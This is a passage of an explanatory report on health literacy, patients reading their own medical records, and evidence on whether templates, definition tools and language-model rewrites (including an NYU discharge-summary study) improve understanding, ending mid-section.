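# Health literacy and patient understanding of medical records: whether AI explanations close the gap, and their risks

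## Health literacy, patient access to records, and how understanding is measured

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information to make decisions and follow care instructions. It covers reading a prescription label, working out what an insurance plan will pay for and, increasingly, reading one's own medical record. Patients in many countries can now read their doctors' notes, blood results and scan reports on a phone, usually through a patient portal (a website or app where they see their records). Clinicians write most of those documents for other clinicians. Hospital staff write the discharge summary at the end of a stay, mainly to tell the next doctor what happened, and it is full of abbreviations.

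Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write or rewrite text on instruction. They can turn a discharge summary into a plain-language version. Some hospitals prepare such versions and have a clinician check them before the patient sees them. Many patients instead paste the record into a chatbot themselves and read the unchecked output. Whether either practice helps people understand their illness, and whether it helps the weakest readers most, depends a good deal on how researchers measure understanding. They use several methods, which often give different results.

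### Tests and questionnaires

The best-known test is the 2003 US National Assessment of Adult Literacy. Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues (2006) reported its health results in *The Health Literacy of America's Adults*, covering more than 19,000 people aged 16 and over in households or prisons. Participants worked with real documents, such as medicine directions and insurance information, and wrote their own answers instead of picking from a list. Of the 28 health tasks, 12 used continuous prose, 12 used forms, charts and similar documents, and 4 required arithmetic.

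The assessment's tasks bear little resemblance to reading a medical record. Only 3 of the 28 concerned interactions between patients and clinicians, while 14 were about prevention and 11 about navigating the health system. None required specialised medical vocabulary. A person could reach the top level without knowing the word "metastatic", so the assessment probably overstates people's ability to read a pathology report. It also tested reading in English, so the lowest level includes people who cannot read English at all, even if they read another language well.

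Clinics and researchers who cannot spend an hour on testing use shorter instruments. One is the Newest Vital Sign, which takes two to three minutes (Weiss, 2018, *The Newest Vital Sign*). A person looks at the nutrition label from a tub of ice cream and answers six questions about it. A score of zero or one indicates a high likelihood of limited health literacy, two or three indicates a possibility of it, and four or more almost always indicates adequate skills.

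European researchers have mostly measured health literacy by asking people how difficult they find health-related tasks. *Health literacy in Europe* (Sørensen, Pelikan and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2011 survey of about 8,000 people in eight countries, which used the 47-item HLS-EU-Q47 questionnaire. Respondents rated tasks from "very easy" to "very difficult", and the researchers converted the answers to a score from 0 to 50, counting 33 or below as limited health literacy. By that threshold, 47.6% of the sample had limited health literacy, ranging from 28.7% in the Netherlands to 62.1% in Bulgaria.

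Clinical studies often use a six-item short form, the HLS-EU-Q6. *Exploring the Relationship Between Susceptibility to Health Misinformation and Vaccine Hesitancy*, a study from Poland, gives the usual scoring: each answer earns 1 to 4 points, and a mean of 2 or less is "inadequate", above 2 and up to 3 "problematic", and above 3 "sufficient". Someone who answers "fairly easy" to all six questions has a mean of exactly 3, which is "problematic". Answering "fairly easy" throughout the 47-item version gives a score of 33.3 out of 50, which is barely "sufficient". Thresholds like these are conventions, and the percentage of people reported in each category can change a lot when many scores are close to a threshold.

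Estimates depend even more on whether researchers test people or ask them to rate themselves. *What is the Prevalence of Low Health Literacy* (Baccolini, Rosso and colleagues, 2021) pooled 99 estimates from the European Union, which then included the UK. The prevalence of low health literacy was 27% in studies that had people recognise medical words, 42% both in studies that used self-ratings and in those that tested reading or arithmetic, and 48% in studies that mixed methods. Although self-ratings and reading or arithmetic tests gave the same overall figure, they could differ widely within a single country. In the Netherlands, self-ratings gave 14% and the tests gave 68%. Those studies sampled different people, which must explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. In South Korea's 2023 national health survey, the same people rated themselves and answered knowledge questions. *Health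 literacy in Korea* reports that an adequate self-rating matched a correct answer to a knowledge question only about 69% of the time.

### Why both "36%" and "9 in 10" circulate

American writers put limited health literacy at either 36% or 88% (nearly 9 in 10) of adults, and both figures come from the 2003 assessment. Kutner and colleagues sorted adults into four levels: 14% were Below Basic, 22% Basic, 53% Intermediate and 12% Proficient (the total is 101% because of rounding). The lower figure combines the bottom two levels, while the higher one includes everyone below Proficient.

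The two figures differ, then, by the Intermediate group, which is more than half the country. *America's Health Literacy* (2008), a brief from the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives a sample task for each level. At Basic, a person can read a pamphlet and give two reasons why somebody without symptoms should have a test. At Intermediate, a person can read a prescription label and work out what time to take the medicine. At Proficient, a person can use a table to calculate an employee's yearly share of health insurance costs. It seems a stretch to say that people who can time their own medication but struggle with the insurance calculation have limited health literacy. On one sample question from the assessment, about high blood pressure, 94% of the Intermediate group answered correctly, compared with 10% of the Below Basic group.

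The larger number began as a more careful claim in HHS's *National Action Plan to Improve Health Literacy* (2010). Citing the 2003 assessment and a 2004 Institute of Medicine report, HHS wrote that nearly 9 out of 10 adults "have difficulty using the everyday health information" that facilities, shops and media routinely offer. That claim is about the materials as much as the people, but later sources mention only the people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes limited health literacy as affecting almost 9 out of 10 adults, and *Evaluating the Readability, Accessibility, and Quality of Online Health Information*, a study of websites about opioid addiction, puts "inadequate" health literacy at nearly 88%. For everyday tasks, 36% is the better figure. Neither figure measures how many people would struggle with an unedited hospital record, because no one in the 2003 assessment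 had to read one.

There are few recent national figures. Yu, Altares and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic disparities in health literacy among American adults*, describe the recent distribution of health literacy across US social groups as unknown. They gave the Newest Vital Sign to 2,829 people online in 2022, and over 60% scored low to moderate. That share includes people whose scores indicate only possible limited health literacy. People over 65 did best in this sample, whereas they did worst in 2003. Older people who take online surveys are probably not typical of their age group.

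General literacy is tested nationally in the US, and the results have worsened. *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (National Center for Education Statistics, 2024) put 28% of US adults at Level 1 or below in 2023, up from 19% in 2017. The survey has no health scale, but adults who struggle with ordinary prose are unlikely to find a discharge summary easier.

Northwestern University's *One in three middle-aged adults struggle with basic, ‘everyday’ health tasks* (2026) describes the most recent study with hands-on health tasks. Chicago patients aged 35 to 64 interpreted prescription labels, read care materials and recalled a doctor's instructions after watching a video of a diagnosis. Of these patients, 32.5% had limited health literacy, defined as "low" or "marginal". They were all from one city and already had a doctor, so the closeness to 36% may be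 chance. The result is still evidence that limited health literacy is not mainly a problem of old age.

### What low health literacy goes with

People who score low on these measures tend to be in worse health. Kutner and colleagues cite earlier work that links low health literacy to more hospital admissions, less screening for diseases such as cancer, and higher rates of disease and death. Baccolini and colleagues add that the link with mortality appears among the elderly, and that people with low health literacy more often fail to take medicines as prescribed. Michael Wolf, the senior author of the Chicago study, told Northwestern University that doctors ask patients whether they take their medicine but not how, so people "don't realize they're making mistakes".

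Limited health literacy may well cause poor outcomes, but most of the studies compare people at a single point in time, and people with low scores differ from others in many ways that also damage health. In the European survey, financial difficulty was the strongest predictor of a low score, ahead of social status, education and age. Advocates often describe the links between health literacy and outcomes as causal. *What is Health Literacy* (2024), from the Center for Health Care Strategies, says limited health literacy "can result in" medication errors, readmissions and higher mortality.

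Poor health could also cause low health literacy scores. Sørensen and colleagues found limited health literacy in 78.1% of respondents who rated their own health "very bad". Someone with three chronic diseases has harder health tasks to do, and so will report more difficulty on a questionnaire that asks how hard those tasks are.

HealthDay's *Limited health literacy common in middle aged primary care patients* (2026), a news summary of the published paper on the Chicago data, reports that patients with low health literacy at first appeared to have worse physical function, but this link lost significance after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups. The link between low health literacy and poorer performance on health management tasks remained. That result is less striking because tasks such as reading a prescription label are close to being health literacy tests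 themselves.

Even if low health literacy does cause harm, clearer text would not necessarily prevent it. A patient may understand that a tablet should be taken with food twice a day but forget to take it or be unable to pay for it. Another may never open the letter. Survey data on literacy and illness cannot show whether clearer text helps. That requires giving some patients the clearer text and others the original, then counting admissions or missed doses in both groups.

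### How patients came to read their records

For most of the twentieth century, patients rarely saw their medical records. A federal privacy rule gave Americans a general right to a copy from 2003, but getting one required a written request, often a fee, and a wait of up to 30 days. In 2010, about a hundred primary care doctors in Boston, rural Pennsylvania and Seattle began a year-long experiment called OpenNotes, in which they invited patients to read their visit notes online. Most patients who read their notes and answered the survey reported feeling more in control of their care, and almost all wanted the access to continue. The experimenters did not test whether patients had understood the notes correctly. OpenNotes grew into a movement, and many US hospitals adopted the practice voluntarily.

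Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016, and the federal rules under it, in force since April 2021, prohibit "information blocking", which includes needlessly delaying a patient's access to electronic records. At first the rules covered a defined set of data, including clinical notes and test results. In October 2022 they expanded to nearly all electronic health information. A clinician may withhold a result to protect someone's life or physical safety, but the prospect of distress is not normally a sufficient reason. Many hospitals therefore release results as soon as they are final, sometimes before any clinician has looked at them. The rules do not require anyone to explain the notes or results to the patient.

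In the European Union and the UK, patients' right to see their records comes from data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, people are entitled to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them on request, normally within a month. This is slower than using a portal. In England, the NHS App, the health service's own portal, changed access in practice. Since late 2023, the contract for general practices has required them to let patients see new entries in their records online. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, note that UK patients can now read scan reports and other test results in the app.

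One concern is that access alone could widen existing inequalities, since about 40% of UK adults struggle with health content. HHS found a similar divide in the US in 2003, when 62% of adults with Proficient health literacy used the internet "some" or "a lot" for health topics, compared with 15% of those Below Basic. These percentages are out of date because far more people are online now, but the people who most need an explanation of their record may still be the least likely to open it.

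### Readability scores

The cheapest way to judge a plain-language version is to let a computer score it. A readability score estimates how hard a text is from the length of its sentences and words. The one that turns up most often in medical studies is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues developed for the US Navy in the 1970s:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

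The result is a US school grade, so 6 means that an average eleven- or twelve-year-old should be able to understand the text. The American Medical Association recommends grade 6 for patient records, and the National Institutes of Health recommends grade 7 to 8, according to *Improving Large Language Models’ Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* (Koohi Habibi Dehkordi, Perl and colleagues, 2025).

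A cancer patient might read "Your nodes are positive" in a report or hear it from a surgeon. The sentence has 4 words and 6 syllables, or 1.5 syllables per word, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 3.67, which suggests that a nine-year-old could read it. The sentence means that the cancer has reached the lymph nodes, but many adults take it for good news. "Your nodes are negative" means the opposite but gets the same score, because it has the same number of words and syllables.

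An accurate explanation can even score as harder to read than the original. "Your lymph nodes contain cancer, which means that the disease has spread beyond the breast" has 15 words and 19 syllables and scores at about grade 5.2, a grade and a half above the sentence it explains.

Readability scores can still quickly identify text that is too hard for most patients, as a text at grade 14 almost certainly is. But the formulas measure only the length of words and sentences, so a human or machine writer aiming for a particular score can reach it by shortening both while the meaning stays obscure. HHS made a similar criticism in 2008, saying that setting a reading grade for printed materials "is not effective" and that writers need to test the materials on the intended readers.

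### The PEMAT checklist

A second method, the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), uses a trained rater instead of a computer. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published it in 2013. For printed material, the rater marks each of 24 statements agree, disagree or, in some cases, not applicable. Seventeen concern understandability, such as whether the purpose is obvious, whether the text uses everyday language and defines its medical terms, and whether headings break it into short sections. The other seven concern actionability, or whether readers can tell what to do next, for instance because the text names at least one action and breaks it into steps. Each set gets its own percentage score, so a leaflet that satisfies 12 of 15 applicable understandability items scores 80% for understandability. Many researchers treat 70% as a pass.

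A careful rater using PEMAT would mark down "Your nodes are positive" because the sentence uses a medical term without defining it. PEMAT also gives credit for things that matter to a sick person and that syllable counts don't measure, such as a clear statement of whom to call. But the rater judges on the reader's behalf, and the items deal with presentation, so a well-organised letter that gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner can score 100%. PEMAT was also made for leaflets and videos about a condition in general, where a publisher has presumably checked the facts once for all readers. Each rewritten medical record is a new text about one person, so its facts need their own check.

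### Measured and perceived comprehension

Researchers can test readers' understanding or ask readers to rate it. Measured comprehension comes from questions with right and wrong answers, such as which medicine the doctors stopped or when the next blood test is. Perceived comprehension comes from asking people how well they understood, typically on a five-point scale. It is much easier to collect, because one question fits every document and nobody has to write an answer key, and it is the main measure in research on AI rewriting. Alabed and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of radiology reports that software had simplified, and their main patient outcome was how understandable people said the reports were.

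Self-ratings are useful because they can identify, without a quiz, patients who find a letter baffling and may stop reading or put off calling the clinic. But a patient who takes "positive" as good news would report understanding the sentence perfectly, so self-ratings can overstate understanding for the patients at most risk. The Korean mismatch between self-ratings and the knowledge question suggests that this error is not rare.

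If researchers write comprehension questions from the plain-language version of a record, a reader can score full marks even if that version omits the most important finding, because no question covers it. Writing the questions from the original record avoids this problem. It also requires someone to decide beforehand what a patient needs to know, and clinicians may disagree about that. Whether readers may look back at the text also matters. In the 2003 assessment they could, which seems realistic for a letter that patients keep at home.

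### How a language model rewrites a record

An LLM starts from a single text that contains an instruction, such as "rewrite this discharge summary for the patient in simple words", followed by the record. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes how likely each token it knows is to come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and repeats the computation until the letter is finished. The probabilities reflect patterns from training, first on an enormous body of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. This process does not by itself check the letter against each fact in the record, so omission, the loss of something important in the record, is always possible. Short, friendly letters leave out most of what is in a hospital file, so a model asked to write one may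 leave out a potassium result that needs repeating. Fabrication, a statement that the record does not support, has the same origin. Letters after heart valve surgery very often mention blood thinners, so a sentence about them is a likely continuation even when the patient's record doesn't mention any.

Forbidding the model to add anything would not solve the second problem, because it can't explain a record without adding information. If the record contains the words "nodes positive", the explanation of what they mean has to come from outside the record. A good plain-language version takes general medical knowledge from the model and every fact about the patient from the record, but the two kinds of sentence look alike in the finished letter.

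Koohi Habibi Dehkordi and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarise 15 discharge notes of heart patients from intensive care, and compared each summary with its note by hand. The summaries averaged about 88% for completeness and contained three factual errors in total. When the researchers first highlighted the detailed medical terms in the notes and adapted the instruction to match, completeness rose to 96% and the errors fell to two. In this set, missing information was a much bigger problem than invented information, and presenting the same record differently recovered most of what was missing. Newer models are stronger, and 15 notes from one specialty are too few to establish an error rate.

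Some details lost in simplifying a letter are trivial, but losing others is a clinically significant error, one that could change what a patient or clinician believes or does about the illness. Leaving out a complicated finding can even lower the letter's reading grade and make it feel clearer. A patient who has only the simplified version cannot notice the error, so someone must read both versions to catch it.

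## What patients misread in jargon and pathology reports

Patients also misread records that no software has processed. Some misreadings come from unfamiliar words, but many come from words patients think they know. Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) tested people on both kinds of words in *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*.

### Thirteen phrases at a state fair

Over three days at the 2021 Minnesota State Fair, the researchers offered visitors a university backpack for answering 13 questions about phrases doctors say or write. The survey was open to adults who were comfortable in English and had no medical or nursing training, and 215 completed it. A die roll determined whether each participant read the phrases on a tablet or heard a voice actor speak them. Some questions were multiple choice, with options such as good news, bad news or unsure. For others, participants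 wrote down what the phrase meant, and two researchers marked their answers.

| Phrase | What the clinician means | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| "You do not have an infection in your blood" | The same | 97% |
| Cancer screening "results are negative" | No sign of cancer | 96% |
| "Your blood culture was negative" | No infection in the blood | 87% |
| "Your chest x-ray was unremarkable" | Good news | 80% |
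| "Your tumor is progressing" | The cancer is getting worse | 79% |
| "Nothing by mouth after 4 pm" | Do not eat or drink | 75% |
| "Your nodes are positive" | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| "Neuro exam is grossly intact" | Good news | 41% |
| "Bugs in your urine" | A urinary infection | 29% |
| X-ray findings are "quite impressive" | Usually bad news | 20% |
| "NPO at 8 am" | Do not eat or drink | 11% |
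| "Have you been febrile?" | Have you had a fever? | 9% |
| "Occult infection" | A hidden infection | 2% |

The exact order in the table doesn't mean much, because explaining "febrile" without prompts is harder than picking "good news" from a list. But participants did worse on the "impressive" X-ray than its place in the table suggests. Only a fifth answered correctly, while random guessing between good news, bad news and unsure would be right a third of the time, so the phrase misled people more than it puzzled them. More people connected "occult infection" with a curse than knew it meant a hidden infection.

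The general public would probably do worse than this, because 65% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about 35% of Americans. However, Gotlieb and colleagues found that age, gender and education predicted little. Only 7 of 39 statistical tests showed a link, and about two would do so by chance. But only 23 participants had no education beyond high school, too few to show how such readers cope. Reading and listening gave similar results on 11 of the 13 questions, so the findings probably apply to written records too.

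A British survey of 105 adults, published in 2003, had also tested two of the phrases. It found that 52% understood that a progressing tumour was bad news, compared with 79% in Minnesota, and 43% understood that positive nodes meant the cancer had spread, compared with 67% in Minnesota. Gotlieb and colleagues suggest that Covid testing taught people what "positive" and "negative" mean in medicine. That may explain part of the rise, although two small samples from different countries are weak evidence of a trend.

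### Why readers go wrong

The most obvious cause of misreading is vocabulary. Dissanayake, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Patient's Information Needs and Understanding When Reading Anatomic Pathology Reports*, asked 15 people in the waiting room of an endoscopy clinic to read three invented bowel reports aloud, underline what they did not know and then summarise each report. Thirteen of the 15 had at least a bachelor's degree, and all of them struggled with most of the technical terms. The term they underlined most was "rectosigmoid colon", which is only the part of the bowel that the sample came from.

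Most participants recognised "carcinoma" as cancer, so they understood the cancer report better than the benign and precancerous ones. For those, some could name no finding or could say only that something was abnormal. Harmless results can therefore be harder to understand than serious ones, and several participants became more anxious when they could not work out the diagnosis.

Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants correctly explained only 48% of the terms they felt confident they knew. That figure understates how well they did, because they never gave a meaning for 37% of those terms. About three-quarters of the explanations they did give were right, and the rest were wrong or only partly right.

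Many confident mistakes involve everyday words that have another meaning in medicine. *The TouCAN Codebook*, a guide to classifying misunderstandings between doctors and patients, separates these words from technical jargon. The distinction is useful because readers who don't know "febrile" can look it up, but they have no reason to look up a familiar word like "negative" or "progressing". One person at the endoscopy clinic thought "resection margins negative for cancer" meant that the tumour was not cancerous. The phrase means that the surgeon cut out a cancer and the pathologist found none at the cut edge. The more confident participants in Minnesota were generally more likely to be right, but confidence offers little protection against this sort of error.

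Abbreviations are easier to deal with, but spelling them out does little if the full term is just as obscure. *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension* describes a randomised trial in which spelling out ten common abbreviations raised comprehension from 62% to 95% among patients with a lot of experience of health care. Fewer than 40% had understood the abbreviations "MI" (myocardial infarction) or "HTN" (hypertension). Spelling out "MI" did not help significantly, because patients need to read "heart attack" instead. In the Minnesota survey, replacing "NPO", a Latin abbreviation, with "nothing by mouth" raised understanding from 11% to 75%, but a quarter of people still did not understand. Gotlieb and colleagues recommend telling patients not to have anything to eat or drink.

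A patient can also know every word in a report and still not understand what the finding means for them, because the report doesn't explain it. Prostate cancer reports give a Gleason score, which grades how abnormal the cancer cells look under the microscope. The scale is usually described as running up to 10, so a 6 sounds middling, but it is the lowest score that pathologists normally give to a cancer found on biopsy. Defining "Gleason score" as a measure of how aggressive a cancer looks would not tell the patient that. Several of Dissanayake's participants read a report with a final diagnosis and then said they would wait for the results. They thought the report was a first look at the tissue, and when asked for the diagnosis, they often searched the end, although the diagnosis was at the beginning.

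### A pathology report written for patients

Cathryn Lapedis, a pathologist at the University of Michigan, and colleagues tested whether a better report could fix most of these misreadings. They published the results in *JAMA* in January 2025 as *Knowledge and Worry Following Review of Standard vs Patient-Centered Pathology Reports*. They randomly assigned 2,238 adults to read one of three versions of a prostate biopsy report, then asked them what it said. According to HealthDay's *Patient-Centered Pathology Reports Improve Prostate Cancer Understanding* (2025), participants were aged 55 to 84, and 799 read the patient-centred report, 706 a standard university report and 733 a standard report from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

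| Share of readers who correctly identified | Patient-centred report | University report | VA report |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the report showed prostate cancer | 93% | 39% | 56% |
| Whether the risk was low or high | 93% | 41% | 36% |
| The total Gleason score | 84% | 48% | 40% |

Of those who read the university report, 61% failed to recognise that it showed cancer, compared with 7% of those who read the patient-centred version. One term may account for much of the difference. Lapedis explains in the University of Michigan's *People find medical test results hard to understand, increasing overall worry* that standard reports call the disease "prostatic adenocarcinoma", whereas the patient-centred report calls it "prostate cancer".

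This arguably made the main question easy, because a reader could answer it by matching the words "prostate cancer" in the report to the question. But patients first need to know whether they have cancer, and word matching explains the results for risk less well. People who read the patient-centred version also reported worry that fitted the facts better. They worried more than the other groups when the report described a high-risk cancer and less when it described a low-risk one, so the report did not simply reassure them.

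Real patients seem to gain less than this. They can search the internet and talk to a doctor, so those with the standard report catch up. In small randomised trials, a US health system gave some patients a patient-centred report as well as the standard one. Among 66 patients with breast cancer, the average knowledge score was 66% with the extra report and 50% without, but the difference was not statistically significant and faded over time. Among 44 people who had had bowel polyps removed, those with the extra report knew slightly less at first (70% against 76%) but more after a month (66% against 41%). *Patient‐centred pathology reporting improves patient experience and understanding of disease* describes a randomised trial at three city clinics with men who had had their prostates removed. The men were tested on whether they could recall their cancer's grade and whether it had grown beyond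 the prostate, and those given the patient-centred report did better.

Few trials have tested patient-centred pathology reports. Steimetz, Mostafidi and colleagues (2024) searched the literature in early 2023 for *Forgotten clientele* and found five eligible studies, two of them randomised.

None of these gains requires an LLM. Pathologists record most biopsy findings in fixed fields, such as the type of cancer and its grade. People can write one plain sentence for each possible entry, have specialists check it, and let ordinary software pick the sentences that apply. This software costs almost nothing to run and cannot invent a finding, though the result can still be wrong if the pathologist makes an entry error or the wording goes out of date. For a common kind of report, the fair test of an LLM is whether it does better than a template like this, since the original report is much easier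 to improve on.

Most studies of LLM-written pathology reports have not set that test. In *Evaluation of prostate cancer pathology reports generated by ChatGPT*, 41 patients with prostate cancer each rated one report written by ChatGPT, and 37 agreed that it was well structured and easy to follow. These ratings measure perceived comprehension, with the original report as the comparison. *Using artificial intelligence to enhance patient comprehension and risk perception* reports that 83% of 208 patients found a ChatGPT summary of a pathology report beneficial. But 36% of the 33 gastrointestinal pathologists surveyed said the summary omitted key clinical details, and 26% found misleading content. ChatGPT rated the appropriate level of concern at 6 out of 10, whereas the pathologists' average was 2.75. A patient who trusted ChatGPT's rating would have worried far more than the finding deserved,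 a problem that the Michigan report had largely solved.

### Where templates fail

Templates work only for findings that their writers anticipated. In the breast cancer trial, the software could not produce a patient-centred report for three patients, about 8% of the reports needed, because they had cancer in both breasts or because a pathologist had described a feature in a non-standard way. Polyp reports were awkward because one colonoscopy can yield several specimens with different diagnoses, while the patient wants a single conclusion. Templates are least likely to help people with rare or complicated findings, who probably need an explanation most.

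Most of the medical record has no fixed fields. A visit note may combine the patient's story, the doctor's suspicions and a plan that depends on next week's blood test. Nobody can write explanations for all of that in advance. An LLM has an advantage here because it can rewrite passages its makers never foresaw.

Even a well-defined template takes work to write and maintain. The breast cancer template needed eight rounds of checking by a pathologist and a surgeon, and the team had to revise its wording when the national staging rules changed partway through. Another template needed rebuilding after the hospital replaced its record software, but the hospital had no technical staff to spare. Some pathologists refused to take part because they thought their reports were only for professionals. Mirza (2026), a pathologist, argues instead in *The Third Reader* that making the report understandable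 to the patient is part of the job.

One could also combine the two methods. In *From complexity to clarity*, researchers had GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, write prostate cancer reports using a validated patient-centred template. They refined the prompt on 20 reports and tested it on 24 others. An LLM can handle non-standard wording that ordinary software cannot, so this approach could make templates work for more reports. But it removes a template's main safeguard, which is that specialists have checked every sentence beforehand.

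For complicated cases, a hospital can offer a conversation with a pathologist. The University of Michigan's *Pathologists aid in patient understanding and quality of care* describes a trial clinic in which a small group of people newly diagnosed with prostate cancer discussed their results with one. Patients can then ask questions that a template doesn't cover, but these meetings would be hard to offer to everyone who has a biopsy.

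### NoteAid and definitions of single terms

A more modest approach leaves the record as it is and explains the hard words. *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Patients Reading Clinical Notes* (2024) cites research in which jargon was the barrier people reported most often when reading clinical notes. The best-tested tool of this kind is NoteAid, which Hong Yu and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts have developed since at least 2013. A user pastes in part of a note. The software finds the medical terms, matches them to concepts in a large US database of medical vocabulary, and retrieves a definition for each from a source such as Wikipedia or MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's health website for the public. It then displays the note with those terms underlined, and the user can hover over a term to see its definition. Because the original text stays on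 the screen, NoteAid cannot omit any of it.

*Improving Electronic Health Record Note Comprehension With NoteAid* (Lalor, Woolf and Yu, 2019) tested NoteAid, software that defines medical terms in patients' notes, on 97 online workers. Participants read passages from real, anonymised notes and chose which of three statements matched the meaning of a highlighted part. Those without help averaged 83.1%, and those with NoteAid averaged 92.3%. A third group, who could search MedlinePlus, averaged 84.9%, which was not significantly better than having no help. The researchers suggest that people who search must first notice what they do not understand. This fits the trouble with words like "negative", which patients may misread without realising it. However, a definition helps only if the software marks the word as needing one.

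The workers were mostly young, and all had adequate health literacy on a standard test. Lalor, Hu and colleagues (2021) therefore repeated the experiment in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of NoteAid in a Community Hospital Setting*, using a 14-question version of its test with 174 diabetes patients and companions at a hospital in Lowell, Massachusetts. Scores averaged 64.6% without definitions and 72.7% with them, a gain of about one question. For 200 online workers who took the same version, the averages were 75.6% and 83.0%.

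The definitions therefore helped both groups about equally and barely changed the gap between them. Hospital participants with NoteAid still scored below online workers without it. The researchers did not find that the benefit varied with education, but the pandemic cut recruitment short and the sample was probably too small to detect a modest difference.

The result also depends on correct definitions, which the team checked by hand before the experiment. Many medical terms and abbreviations have several meanings ("MI" can also stand for mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve), and software that picks the wrong one gives patients a clear explanation of a condition they don't have. The trials therefore show what accurate definitions can do, without measuring how often NoteAid would supply them unaided.

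Language models have since taken over parts of this process. *EHR Interaction Between Patients and AI* (2023) describes a version of NoteAid in which one component, MedJEx, predicts which words a patient will find difficult and another, README, defines them in everyday language. LLMs then explain the note and answer questions about it.

Small models are still unreliable at some of these tasks. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model that can run on modest hardware, on terms from patients' notes. The general version chose the right definition from five similar ones 76% of the time. When asked whether a term was jargon in its context, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It sometimes missed everyday words with special clinical meanings, which patients also miss. The version with extra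 medical training did slightly worse on both tasks and tended to label almost anything in a clinical note as jargon. The leading models are far larger and probably do better, but hospitals that want to keep records on their own computers often consider small ones.

Defining every hard word can also overwhelm the reader. Jang, Sultana and colleagues, in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Identifying and Prioritizing Important Medical Jargons* (2026), asked LLMs to pick out and rank the terms that matter most to a particular patient, and compared their choices with physicians' choices on 90 notes. The physicians typically marked only five to eight terms per note. Under the stricter method of matching terms, the best model scored 0.43, where 1 means finding every term the physicians chose and no others. Under looser matching, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini outperformed the small open models.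 Some of the shortfall reflects the task itself, since pairs of physicians reading the same note agreed only moderately on which terms were important.

Giving an LLM definitions to use when it rewrites a report brings back the problem of terms being matched to the wrong definitions. *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports* (2026) warns that wrongly matched or unrelated definitions can introduce information that the report does not support. NoteAid shows a definition in its own box beside the original words, so a suspicious reader might notice that it does not fit. In a rewritten report, the error is blended into the text and is harder to notice.

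The Massachusetts group has also gone beyond definitions and built a small LLM that reads a discharge note and teaches its contents in conversation (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025, *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*). The researchers trained it first on invented conversations and then by trial and error, in which the chatbot explained a note to a simulated patient and was rewarded according to the patient's score on a quiz. The simulated patient was GPT-4o-mini, another LLM, which can already define most medical words, so its scores are weak evidence that a person would learn as much. The researchers therefore also ran 15-minute sessions with human volunteers, most of them recruited at the university. Those taught by the chatbot understood more than those taught by people without medical expertise. But unlike NoteAid users, the volunteers could not see the note.

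## New York: rewriting 50 hospital discharge summaries

Templates and pop-up definitions avoid having a machine rewrite the record, but they help little with a discharge summary, which is largely free text. A patient who wants to know what happened in hospital needs a short account of it more than a definition of every hard word. In 2023, doctors at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, write such accounts from real records. Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*. They believe theirs was the first study to try this with the new generation of models. The rewritten summaries were far easier to read, but in almost half of the reviews, the reviewer found something wrong with the summary.

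### Six weeks of prompt writing

The researchers randomly numbered the 5,025 discharge summaries that the group's hospitals produced in June 2023 and took the 200 with the lowest numbers. One reviewer removed summaries from outside general internal medicine and those of patients who had died. The 50 lowest-numbered summaries that remained became the sample. The patients' median age was 65.5, and they typically stayed five days. Random selection kept the team from picking tidy records, but all 50 came from one month and one specialty.

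A council of patients and relatives advised on what makes a summary easy to use. The team then kept eight elements: the admission date, the discharge date, the reason for admission, the history of the illness, the course of the stay, the diagnoses, the procedures and the name of the discharging doctor. It dropped others, including the billing table and the section on diagnostic studies, such as scans. The rewritten summary had to fit on one page and answer questions such as "What brought me to the hospital".

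Several physicians wrote prompts independently, going through hundreds of versions, and met weekly for six weeks to compare results. They all wanted a summary that a patient could read "at a sixth grade reading level". The prompt they chose also included sample records with good rewrites, which the team excluded from the final 50. Few patients who paste a record into a chatbot will prepare this carefully. The study therefore tested a well-made hospital tool, but without the clinician review that a hospital would normally add.

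Two groups of doctors rated the output, and no patients took part. Zaretsky and Kim, who had both helped to write the prompt, scored all 50 summaries for understandability on the PEMAT checklist. The second group, 25 resident physicians, compared the plain-language versions with the originals. Two residents independently reviewed each summary, for a total of 100 reviews. They rated accuracy from 1 to 6, noted whether any inaccuracy might be unsafe, and checked whether the eight elements were present.

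### Readability gains and disputed accuracy

The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 11.0 to 6.2. Patients lost nothing from some of the cuts. Zaretsky and colleagues suspect the originals contained a lot of duplicated text, and Zaretsky says in *Artificial intelligence can help create patient friendly discharge summaries* that software had filled in some sections, such as laboratory results.

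The PEMAT score rose from 13% to 81%. The two raters agreed on 97% of items, but many items concern visible features, such as headings and short sections, that the prompt was meant to produce. The raters did not score actionability, because NYU puts its advice on what to do next in a separate document.

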